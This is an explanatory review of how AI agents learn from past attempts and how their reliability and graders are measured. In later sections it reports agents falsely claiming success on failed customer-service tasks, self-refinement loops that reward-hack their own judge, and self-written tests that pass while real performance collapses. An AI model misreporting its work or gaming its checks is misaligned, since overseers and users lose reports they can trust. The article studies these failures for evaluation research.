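# Evaluating Whether AI Agents Reliably Learn from Repeated Runs

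## How agents learn from their own past attempts

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as opening web pages, running commands, editing files and issuing payments. People give agents multi-step tasks, many of which are similar. The language model carries nothing over from one task to the next, because its weights (the numbers produced by training) stay the same and it loses whatever it read or wrote during a task when the session closes. *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), traces recurring errors in agents to this lack of memory between tasks.

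Many agents write notes after a task and read them before a later one. Some also rewrite their own software. These agents can improve with use, but they can also accumulate mistakes, or their scores can rise for reasons unrelated to what they wrote.

### One refund request, step by step

An imaginary agent handles refund requests for a web shop. A customer asks for a refund on a kettle she bought five weeks ago, which the shop's rules allow. The agent opens her account, looks at the table of recent orders, finds no kettle and replies that no such order exists. Everything from her request to that reply is one attempt.

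A grader now decides whether the attempt succeeded. It can be a program that checks the shop's database for a refund of the right amount on the right order. It can also be a test suite, a person, or another language model that reads the record of what the agent did. Here the database shows no refund, so the attempt counts as a failure.

Next, a language model (often the same one) reads that record and writes a lesson. Here the lesson is that the account page lists only the latest orders, so the agent should open the full order history before telling a customer that an order does not exist. A lesson can be a note, a rule, a workflow or a skill, and it is stored in the agent's memory, which persists between attempts. The simplest systems just append it. Others rewrite or merge what they have stored into shorter, more general lessons, which is called consolidation. Luo and colleagues distinguish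 three levels of abstraction in memory: raw logs of past attempts, corrected or critiqued versions of single attempts, and rules that summarise many similar attempts. For the refund agent, these would be the full list of clicks, the note about the kettle, and perhaps a rule that this shop's summary pages are incomplete.

A week later, a customer asks for a refund on a lamp. Before the agent takes its first step, its software searches the memory, finds the kettle lesson and adds it to the model's prompt. This changes the model's input but not the model itself. The agent then opens the full history, finds the lamp and issues the refund.

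*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent on a test shopping site that had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, it read the "Recent Orders" table and gave the date of the latest purchase. With stored hints, it went to the full order history and found the earliest. This is one hand-picked case, so it shows how stored hints can help but not how often they do.

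A learning run is one pass through a whole sequence of tasks, with the agent keeping its memory from one task to the next. By the time it serves the fiftieth customer, the agent has been shaped by the previous forty-nine. The agent can also learn mistakes this way. If the grader had accepted "no such order exists" as a correct refusal, the agent could have stored that reply as the way to handle missing orders. Some systems test a lesson before relying on it, but the two memory methods below do not.

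### Retries and inherited changes

An agent can also correct itself during an attempt. The refund agent might reread its draft reply, notice that it never opened the order history, and go back to check it. That helps the current customer, but it will help the next one only if something from the correction is saved to memory.

Ouyang and colleagues measured the effects of memory and retries on the 187 shopping tasks of WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out errands on working test websites. Their agent, built on the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved 39.0% of the tasks with one try and no memory. When it made five tries at each task and the model picked the best, it solved 42.2%. With memory, it solved 49.7% with one try and 55.1% with five. On these tasks, adding memory raised the success rate more than adding retries did. The two effects can also mix, because the agent with both memory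 and five tries compared its tries with one another and stored what it learned.

Wiping the memory between tasks separates the two effects. Whatever benefit survives the wipe came from work inside the task.

### Where a change can persist

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide an agent into a foundation model and the scaffold around it: prompts, memory, tools and control code. Another common word for the scaffold is harness. A lasting change to the refund agent could sit in any of four places:

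- In its notes, as the sentence about the order history.
- In a skill, meaning a stored procedure for a recurring job, such as "find the order, compare the delivery date with the refund period, pay".
- In the harness code, if someone (or the agent) rewrites the order-lookup tool to return every order and not only the last few.
- In the model's weights, through further training on refund conversations.

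Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower but more stable. An operator can undo a scaffold change by deleting a bad note or restoring yesterday's code. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of programming agents, divides methods further into memory, skills, tools, context, agent code, harness and model, but the main distinction is still between scaffold and weights. The designs described next all leave the weights unchanged.

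### Agent Workflow Memory: routines from successes

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, built a memory from successes only. In the online version of their method, tasks arrive one at a time. After each attempt, a language model reads the instruction and the record and judges whether the attempt succeeded, without access to the right answer. From attempts judged successful, the model extracts workflows, which are routines likely to come up again. Each workflow has a short description and a series of steps, and each step contains a description of the page, the reasoning and the action. The prompt asks for variables in place of particulars, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". A successful kettle refund might produce the workflow "find an order by product name".

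The new workflow joins the others for that website, and all of them go into the prompt for the next task there, without a search. This is possible because the store stays small. Wang and colleagues counted about seven workflows per example. Workflows can also build on one another. On a map site, the agent first learned "find a place by its name" and later extended it into "get the zip code of a place".

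With GPT-4 as the model, the method solved 35.5% of WebArena's 812 tasks. The best published autonomous agent at the time solved 23.5%, and the same agent framework, limited to the page format that Wang and colleagues used, solved 15.0%. These models are old, so the absolute numbers no longer matter much. WebArena makes several tasks from each template, so one workflow can nearly solve all the tasks from a template. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran a subset of 197 tasks, each from a different template, and got 33.2% against 20.5%. This is decent evidence that the method helps even when tasks aren't near-copies of each other, although tasks in the subset still share websites.

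It is less clear that the abstraction caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the model-written workflows with a crude rule that keeps distinct successful action sequences and drops invalid steps. The rule scored 35.6% on WebArena, almost the same as the model-written workflows. On Mind2Web, a second benchmark of web tasks, the model-written workflows scored modestly higher.

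Researchers also tried turning workflows into functions that the agent could call as a single action, but the agent called one in only 18.5% of tasks. Fixed procedures can be a problem in tasks like booking a flight, where typing a city brings up a list of airports. A function that runs preset steps cannot choose from that list, whereas an agent given the workflow in its prompt is free to deviate from it.

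The method's design has two weaknesses. The verdicts come from a model and are sometimes wrong, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect workflows can enter the memory and lower performance. The method also learns nothing from failures or from recoveries after a mistake, as *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out. For example, it could never have stored the kettle lesson above, because that lesson came from a failed attempt.

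### ReasoningBank: lessons from failures too

In ReasoningBank, an agent writes lessons from its failed attempts as well as its successful ones. After each attempt, the agent's own model labels the result a success or a failure. It then gets a different prompt for each outcome, either to explain why the attempt worked or to reflect on why it failed and how to prevent that failure. In both cases it writes at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The model is told to write strategies that do not depend on a particular website or query.

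The software appends the lessons to the memory without pruning or merging them. It stores them with the original task and an embedding of that task, which is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a new task comes in, the software finds the most similar past task and copies its lessons into the prompt. The agent must then discuss at each step whether to use each lesson. For example, a lamp refund would retrieve the lessons from the kettle refund but not those about changing a delivery address.

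Ouyang and colleagues tested this on 684 WebArena tasks with three models. Success rates rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the shopping tasks, the success rate was 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures added. That difference is only six tasks out of 187, so it is weak evidence that adding lessons from failures helps.

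More memory in the prompt did not help. With lessons from one past task the agent solved 49.7% of the shopping tasks, with lessons from two 46.0%, and with lessons from four 44.4%. Ouyang and colleagues suspect conflicts and noise among the lessons. Their tables also show ReasoningBank ahead of Agent Workflow Memory, but they rebuilt the older method with ReasoningBank's retrieval in order to isolate what each one writes down. The comparison is fair for that purpose, and it does not test the older method as its inventors ran it. (Later re-tests of both methods, over several learning runs, are a separate matter.)

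Both methods use two graders. A model's verdict determines what goes into the memory, while the benchmark's own check, which the agent never sees, produces the published score.

### Agents that edit their own code

A refund agent that can edit itself might read the logs of its failed requests, decide that its order-lookup tool is at fault, and rewrite the tool. The new version would then run on a fixed sample of test requests, called the evaluation set. A round is one cycle of proposing a change, testing it, and keeping or rejecting it. A promotion replaces the current agent with the changed one, and it is false if the change brought no real improvement.

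The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, put a benchmark in place of the proof. Their system starts with one programming agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and it keeps an archive of every working descendant. In each round:

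1. The system picks a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection, and many existing offspring lower it.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and implements it in a copy of its own code.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the strongest children go on to 200 tasks.
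5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The last step is deliberate. The agent that finished best had ancestors that scored below their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, against 20.0% for the starting agent. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a programming benchmark not used in its development, against 14.2% for the starting agent. The Polyglot gain is better evidence of general improvement than the SWE-bench gain. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stay fixed throughout. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can also be edited.

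Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, use a greedier rule in their system, SICA. The best agent so far always makes the next edit. "Best" refers to a utility that combines success with cost and speed:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Cost and time count only up to $10 and 300 seconds per problem, and a timeout halves the result. Under these weights, an agent that solved nothing, instantly and for free, would get 0.5, the same as an agent that solved half its problems at $5 and 150 seconds each. This extreme case did not occur, but an agent's utility can rise without the agent becoming more reliable. SICA's success rate on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 rounds. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early gain to quicker file editing and lower cost, since their five-minute limit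 had held the first version back.

### The claim and its rivals

All these designs rest on the claim that what an agent stores from earlier attempts makes it succeed more often and more consistently on tasks it has not yet seen. Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, measures how often the agent succeeds. Pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, measures consistency. Consistency matters to a shop because a refund agent that gets the same request right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday is a problem whatever its average. The similar-looking pass@k is a much easier standard, since it is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Showing that the stored memory caused the improvement requires a matched control, in which the same agent attempts the same tasks with the same budget but with its memory removed or wiped.

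Without such a control, a refund agent whose score climbs from one month to the next may owe the climb to something other than its lessons:

- Chance: an unchanged agent can solve different numbers of the same fifty requests on two occasions, and the later occasion may just be the luckier one.
- Easier tasks: the later requests may be simpler than the earlier ones, or close copies of them.
- More computation: the changed agent may spend more steps or tries on each request, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did once they had added repeated attempts to their workflow, and the old agent might do as well on the same budget.
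- A lenient grader: the grader may accept replies that only look like a settled refund, and the lessons may teach the agent to produce more of them.
- A benchmark fitted by repetition: after many rounds on one evaluation set, such as SICA's fixed 50 tasks, the surviving changes may suit those tasks and few others.

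## Measuring reliability over repeated attempts

The refund agent's results vary even when its memory is empty. A language model picks its words partly at random, so two attempts at the same kettle refund can take different paths. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned this randomness off where they could and still got different results from repeated attempts. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as hardware rounding and changing server load. For an agent that does not learn, reliability means how dependably it succeeds on repeated attempts at the same task from the same starting point. An evaluator needs this baseline before measuring any gain from learning.

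### Estimating pass^k from a batch of attempts

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. The benchmark tests customer-service agents. An agent talks with a customer played by a language model and changes records in a database. The request and the starting database are the same in each attempt, but the conversation varies. The grader compares the final database with the single correct outcome and checks that the agent's replies contain the required information.

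Measuring this directly would take many groups of k attempts. The estimator that Yao and colleagues give needs only n attempts at each task, where n is at least k. If c of them succeed, the estimates for that task are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The first fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. The second formula subtracts from 1 the share that contain only failures. With k = 1, both reduce to c/n, the ordinary success rate, which is pass@1. An agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts gets a pass^2 of 28/45, or 62%, and a pass@2 of 44/45, or 98%.

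The estimate for a single task is very noisy when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts. The formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, which the paper describes as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, however, that chance is 0.8^8, or 17%. The formula is still right on average. Ten successes give an estimate of 100%, nine give 20%, eight give 2.2%, and seven or fewer give zero. Weighted by how often an agent with an 80% success rate gets each result, these estimates average 17%. A usable estimate therefore requires many tasks or an n well above k.

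A simpler method is to raise the observed success rate to the power k. For eight successes in ten, this gives 17%, which happens to be correct here. But over many batches of ten attempts by the same agent, the estimate averages about 29%, because lucky batches raise the average more than unlucky ones lower it.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two refund agents each have a pass@1 of 80%. One has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its pass^8 is about 17%. The other always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, so its pass^8 is 80%. The ranking reverses under pass@8, where the first agent scores almost 100% and the second still scores 80%. The shop can work around the second agent's failures by having staff handle the kinds of request it fails, but it can't do this with the first agent, which might fail on any request.

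Real agents fall between these extremes. In the 2024 τ-bench results, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on average and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so there must have been some tasks that it nearly always solved.

Newer models differ a lot in how reliably they repeat a success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test with 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. These pass^20 figures are inflated because they come from the simpler method, which counts a task solved 19 times out of 20 as 36% in the average, while the τ-bench estimator would count it as zero. The contrast between the two models is still large. Coding agents show a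 similar spread on a smaller scale, with model scores in *SWE Atlas* (2026) dropping by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3.

An average can also stay nearly the same while individual results change. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in five repeats, but only 12 of them passed every time. The mean score over all tasks still moved by 0.03 or less for every model, because gains and losses cancelled out. The share of tasks with inconsistent results also varied between sets of repeats. With Anthropic's Sonnet model, it was 25.3% of 87 tasks in one set and 46.0% in another, which used the same configuration and 50 of those tasks. A before-and-after comparison could show a change that large even if the agent had learned nothing.

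An agent can be consistent without being reliable, for example by refusing every refund, including those it should grant. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, divides the share of cases on which all k attempts agree into the share on which they are all correct (pass^k) and the share on which they agree on a wrong answer. Evaluators who report only agreement could count a repeated mistake as progress.

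The gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows how often an agent can find a solution but does not find it dependably. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that pass@k describes repeated tries by the current model and neither predicts nor limits what training can achieve. The same caution makes sense for lessons, because a note can supply a fact that the agent would never have come across in a hundred tries.

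### Chains of steps and retries

Success probabilities also multiply across the steps of a single attempt. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and one failed step ruins the task. The attempt then succeeds with probability 0.98^50, or 36%. Raising each step's success rate to 99% would increase this to about 60%, so a lesson that makes every step slightly more reliable can have a large effect on a long task.

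Now add a checker that catches 80% of failed steps and lets the agent retry each of them once. The chance that a step ends in success becomes:

0.98 + 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.9957

Over 50 steps, that gives about 81%. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that a retry has the same 98% chance as the first try, and that the checker raises no false alarms.

The assumption about retries is probably the weakest. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish transient errors, which a retry can correct, from persistent ones, which reflect a systematic blind spot. If the refund agent misreads the refund period, it may well misread it again. If half the failures were persistent, the 81% would fall to about 54%. Some steps, such as a payment to the wrong customer, also can't be retried.

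A checker's false alarms make the agent redo work that was fine. This wastes time, and repeating a completed refund would pay the customer twice. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a language model used as a checker has the same reliability problems as the agent it supervises. It may therefore miss the errors that the agent tends to make.

Dependence between steps can raise or lower an attempt's chance of success. An early mistake about which order the customer means can make all the later steps wrong, so they no longer have a 98% chance of success. But if all the failed steps fell within 2% of the attempts, the other 98% of attempts would succeed, even without a checker.

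### The Princeton reliability study

Pass^k measures reliability over repeated attempts under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University developed a broader account of reliability, with four dimensions and twelve metrics, drawing on how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries treat it.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether attempts at the same task all succeed or all fail |
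| Consistency | Action mix | Whether attempts use the same kinds of action |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether the actions come in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and other resource use vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, relative to normal |
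| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and result, which reflects both of the above |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
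| Safety | Harm | How serious the violations are when they occur |

Each task's outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the task's observed success rate. The score is 1 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and 0 if half succeed. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier-based score for predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

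Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The team used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and left out 24 others in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made 20% of tool calls fail, and asked the agents after each task how confident they were.

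Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the updated results. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The figures below come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
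|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |

From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, accuracy on GAIA rose by 24 points and reliability by 0.04. The Flash models' reliability rose more, by 0.10 on GAIA and 0.14 on τ-bench. The Princeton team found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

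How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the team built the reliability score. Accuracy across the 15 agents ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and every agent scores at least 0.84 on it, so that part has little room to rise. The consistency scores are more informative. The least accurate agent and GPT-5.5 both score 0.72 on consistency, despite average accuracies of 16.7% and 71.1%. The weaker agent does better on outcome consistency because the formula gives full marks to a task that an agent always fails. Higher accuracy hasn't brought steadier behaviour by itself, but the overall reliability score is a poor guide to how often an agent will succeed on every attempt at a task.

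Five attempts per task also leave noise in the metric. An agent with exactly a 50% chance of success on a task would average 0.2 for outcome consistency, although its true value is 0. An earlier version of the formula was worse, giving zero to every task unless all attempts succeeded or all failed. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes in five attempts. The team also blocked several ways agents could find the GAIA answers, including copies on the web, and reports that the general trend held in the updated results.

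The evidence covers two benchmarks, each run with one harness. The τ-bench sample is so small that the ten-point gain in accuracy from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro amounts to fewer than three tasks, so GAIA is the firmer basis for the comparison.

### How learning can raise pass@1 and leave pass^k flat

Suppose the shop has 100 kinds of request. The refund agent always succeeds on 50 of them and has a 20% chance of succeeding on each of the others. Its pass@1 is 60% and its pass^8 is 50%. After it builds up a memory, its chance on the harder requests rises to 60%. Pass@1 rises to 80%, but pass^8 only reaches 51%, because eight successes in a row at 60% each are very unlikely.

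A different set of lessons could make the agent succeed every time on 25 of the harder requests and not help with the other 25. Pass@1 would again be 80%, but pass^8 would be 75%. The gains described earlier for Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank are in average success, so they fit either pattern.

A lesson may help on only some attempts, because the memory search can miss it when a customer words a request oddly, or the agent can have it in its prompt and not follow it. Lessons can also do harm that barely changes the average. If a new lesson causes one failure in ten on a request the agent used to handle every time, pass@1 on that request drops by 10 points and pass^8 drops by 57 points.

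*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures such changes task by task. It sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes and never solves, then uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the number of successes on each task under two settings. The test checks whether the changes tend in one direction, giving larger changes more weight. A rise from one success in three attempts to two counts as an improvement in this test and in pass@1, but it doesn't raise pass^3. Reporting the test alongside pass^k would show whether lessons help an agent solve hard tasks more often without yet making it reliable on them.

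### Why a learning run does not supply repeated attempts

The formulas for pass^k assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Attempts within a learning run break both assumptions, even if every customer makes the same request, because a lesson from an early attempt can change the chance of success on every later one.

If the agent fails twice, stores the kettle lesson and then succeeds eight times, the estimator puts pass^8 at 2.2%, although the agent may now be close to perfect on that request. The estimate would also be 2.2% if the agent succeeded eight times, stored a bad lesson and then failed twice, even though it might now fail every time. The formula uses only the number of successes and ignores their order, which is what matters here.

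An evaluator can get true repeats by copying the memory at a chosen point in the learning run, starting every attempt from that copy, and preventing the agent from saving new lessons. Doing the same with an empty memory gives the baseline. The pass^k measured from the copy applies only to that memory, and a second learning run could produce a different memory.

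## Judging whether an attempt succeeded

The success rates in the previous section are accurate only if the grader's verdicts are right. A wrong verdict in an ordinary benchmark distorts one score, but in a learning run it can also put a bad lesson into the agent's memory and affect later customers.

### What graders can see and who controls them

| Grader | What it sees | Who controls it | What it can miss |
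|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the final state | The database or files after the attempt | The operator | Forbidden steps that led to the right result |
| Hidden tests | How the agent's work behaves on cases the agent hasn't seen | The operator | Situations the tests leave out |
| User correction | The result that reached the user | The user | Errors that users don't notice or report |
| Separate model with a rubric | The finished work, and sometimes the steps behind it | The operator, who writes the rubric | Anything outside the rubric or the model's view |
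| The agent itself | Its own record of the attempt | The agent | Errors that come from its own misunderstanding |

Checking the final state avoids relying on the agent's claims, which matters because agents often report work they haven't done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service attempts by eight families of models. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in 45% to 48% of the attempts that failed the database check. Five language models asked to spot these false claims did poorly, tending to rate attempts with confident closing messages as successful. Guessing would rate a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real one 50% of the time, and no judge model did so more than 65% of the time with any prompt, even with the full task specification.

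Judges do better when they can compare a written answer with an answer key. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a judge that had the correct answers agreed with human graders on 48 of 50 cases. Human graders don't always agree with each other either. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of graduate students who watched recordings of phone agents agreed on success or failure 88.4% of the time.

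A database check can miss skipped steps. If the refund agent pays the right amount without checking that the customer is eligible, the final database still looks correct. An agent that stores this attempt as a success may learn to skip the eligibility check. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found broken procedures in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct attempts on a simulated support desk to test whether a model could catch this kind of error. Four types of fault, including the skipped eligibility check, left the reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct attempts just as often, so it could not tell them apart. When the same model saw every step and was told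 to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct attempts. It still missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi added to replies. These were artificial faults in scripted attempts, whereas on real failures Advani's judges remained close to guessing even when told to go through each attempt turn by turn.

Corrections from users are outside the agent's control, but they arrive late and are one-sided. A customer who never received her refund may complain after a week, while one who received too much probably won't. An agent that counts a run as successful when no one complains would record some overpayments as successes.

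### The arithmetic of a noisy grader

Suppose a grader passes 90% of true successes and 20% of failures. If the refund agent succeeds on 50 of 100 requests, the grader passes 45 of the successes and 10 of the failures. Of the 55 attempts stored as successes, 82% actually succeeded.

On harder requests the agent succeeds only 20 times in 100. The grader now passes 18 successes and 16 failures, so only 53% of the stored successes are real. The grader is as good as before, but there are more failures for it to pass by mistake.

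In general, if the agent's true success rate is p and the grader passes a share a of successes and a share b of failures:

share of stored successes that are real = a × p / (a × p + b × (1 − p))

| Agent's true success rate | Stored successes that are real | Stored failures that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 47% |
| 50% | 82% | 89% |
| 20% | 53% | 97% |
| 5% | 19% | 99% |

An agent's stored successes are least trustworthy on hard tasks, where it most needs a good example. This is a particular risk for Agent Workflow Memory, which learns only from attempts judged successful. On easy tasks, the attempts marked as failures are the less trustworthy ones. At a 90% success rate, more than half of them had actually succeeded, so an agent that learns from failures would often explain mistakes it never made.

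On hard tasks, making the grader pass fewer failures helps more than making it recognise more successes. At a 20% success rate, cutting the share of failures it passes from 20% to 5% raises the share of attempts in memory that really succeeded from 53% to 82%. Passing every real success instead raises that share only to 56%. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. A grader that rejected every attempt would be right 80% of the time on these tasks, but the agent would have no successes to learn from.

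The noise also distorts measured progress. When the true success rate is 20%, this grader passes 34% of attempts. An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them, but *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that these rates can depend on the attempts being judged and may not carry over from one agent to another. Suppose the refund agent's lessons only make its replies sound more confident, and the grader starts passing 40% of failures. The reported success rate would rise from 34% to 50% while the true rate stayed at 20%.

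Estimating a judge's error rates takes many examples. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct attempts, but its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real attempts were faulty, only 55% of its warnings would be right.

### Whether better verdicts produce better lessons

Wrong verdicts may do less damage in practice than the arithmetic suggests. The judge in ReasoningBank was right 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges with different accuracies. The agent's success rate was similar when the judge was between 70% and 90% accurate, and highest when the judge was always right. One possible reason is that a misjudged attempt can still teach the agent something true about a website, such as where to find the order history.

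A correct pass-or-fail label can also be less useful than an explanation. *Hippo* (2026) describes a memory system whose judge diagnoses failures and tries to tell genuine successes from lucky ones. Replacing this judge with the official pass-or-fail labels lowered success rates on all five WebArena websites, by 1.8 to 8.5 points. The change removed both the diagnoses and the check for luck, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

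*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra with a working memory on simulated physical tasks, with and without official results after each attempt. Its success rate on installing a gear was 65% with results and 25% without, but on tightening a nut it was 30% with results and 60% without. Each of these rates comes from one sequence of 20 attempts, so chance could explain much of the difference. Late in the sequences, the average score across eight tasks was 98.0 with results and 90.0 without. An agent without the working memory scored 71.2. Official results seem to have helped overall, but the agent also learned a good deal without them.

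### Self-correction and reward hacking

Researchers met the same problem when they asked language models to correct their own answers. *Self-Refine* (2023) reported clear gains from having a model criticise and rewrite its work. When the task was to change the sentiment of a text, the research team compared the model's first and revised versions blind, and preferred the revised version 75% of the time and the first 21%.

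In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction on questions with definite answers. A model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again up to twice. In one version, the researchers used the correct answer to stop the process once the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

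| Model and test | First answer | Correct answers used to stop | Model decides alone, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When correct answers are used to decide which responses to revise, revision can't lower a score, because the model revises only wrong answers. Without them, GPT-3.5 turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse on the mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues found that earlier reports of success, including those for the Reflexion method, had relied on correct answers in this way. They also found that debate among several copies of a model was less accurate than a majority vote over the same number of responses (83.0% against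 88.2% with nine responses).

Repeated feedback can also lead to reward hacking, in which a system raises its grader's score without doing better at what the grader is supposed to measure. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model both write and judge college application essays. Over five rounds of revision with GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the last essays had got worse, even though the model's weights never changed. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Pan and colleagues also describe another 2024 study, in which repeatedly rewriting tweets to increase engagement made them more toxic.

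Later work has weakened the general claim that models can't judge their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to rate its own code patches, then tested the patches. In a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The score fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same turn. Just telling the model that it had written the patch did not cause the bias. The GPT-6 Astra results also suggest that an agent can learn without official verdicts when it can see the effects of its actions, which Huang's models could not do.

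### Agents that write their own tests

An agent that writes its own tests has more control over how it is graded than one that only reviews its own answers. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that improve programs for playing Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a language model reads the current program, its tests and their results, then submits new versions of the program and the tests. The researchers measure real performance with 30 games that the agent never sees, run under changed conditions such as controls that sometimes repeat the previous action.

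Guo and colleagues tried seven models on five games with no safeguard. In all 35 combinations, the final program scored at least 70% on the agent's own tests, but 15 did worse than random play. Six of these were Pong programs that lost every point, which is barely worse than random play. GPT-5.5's programs passed all its own tests in every game, but in the hidden games they averaged 7.4 points on Breakout, where the human reference score is 30.5, and zero on Seaquest, where random play scores 68.4.

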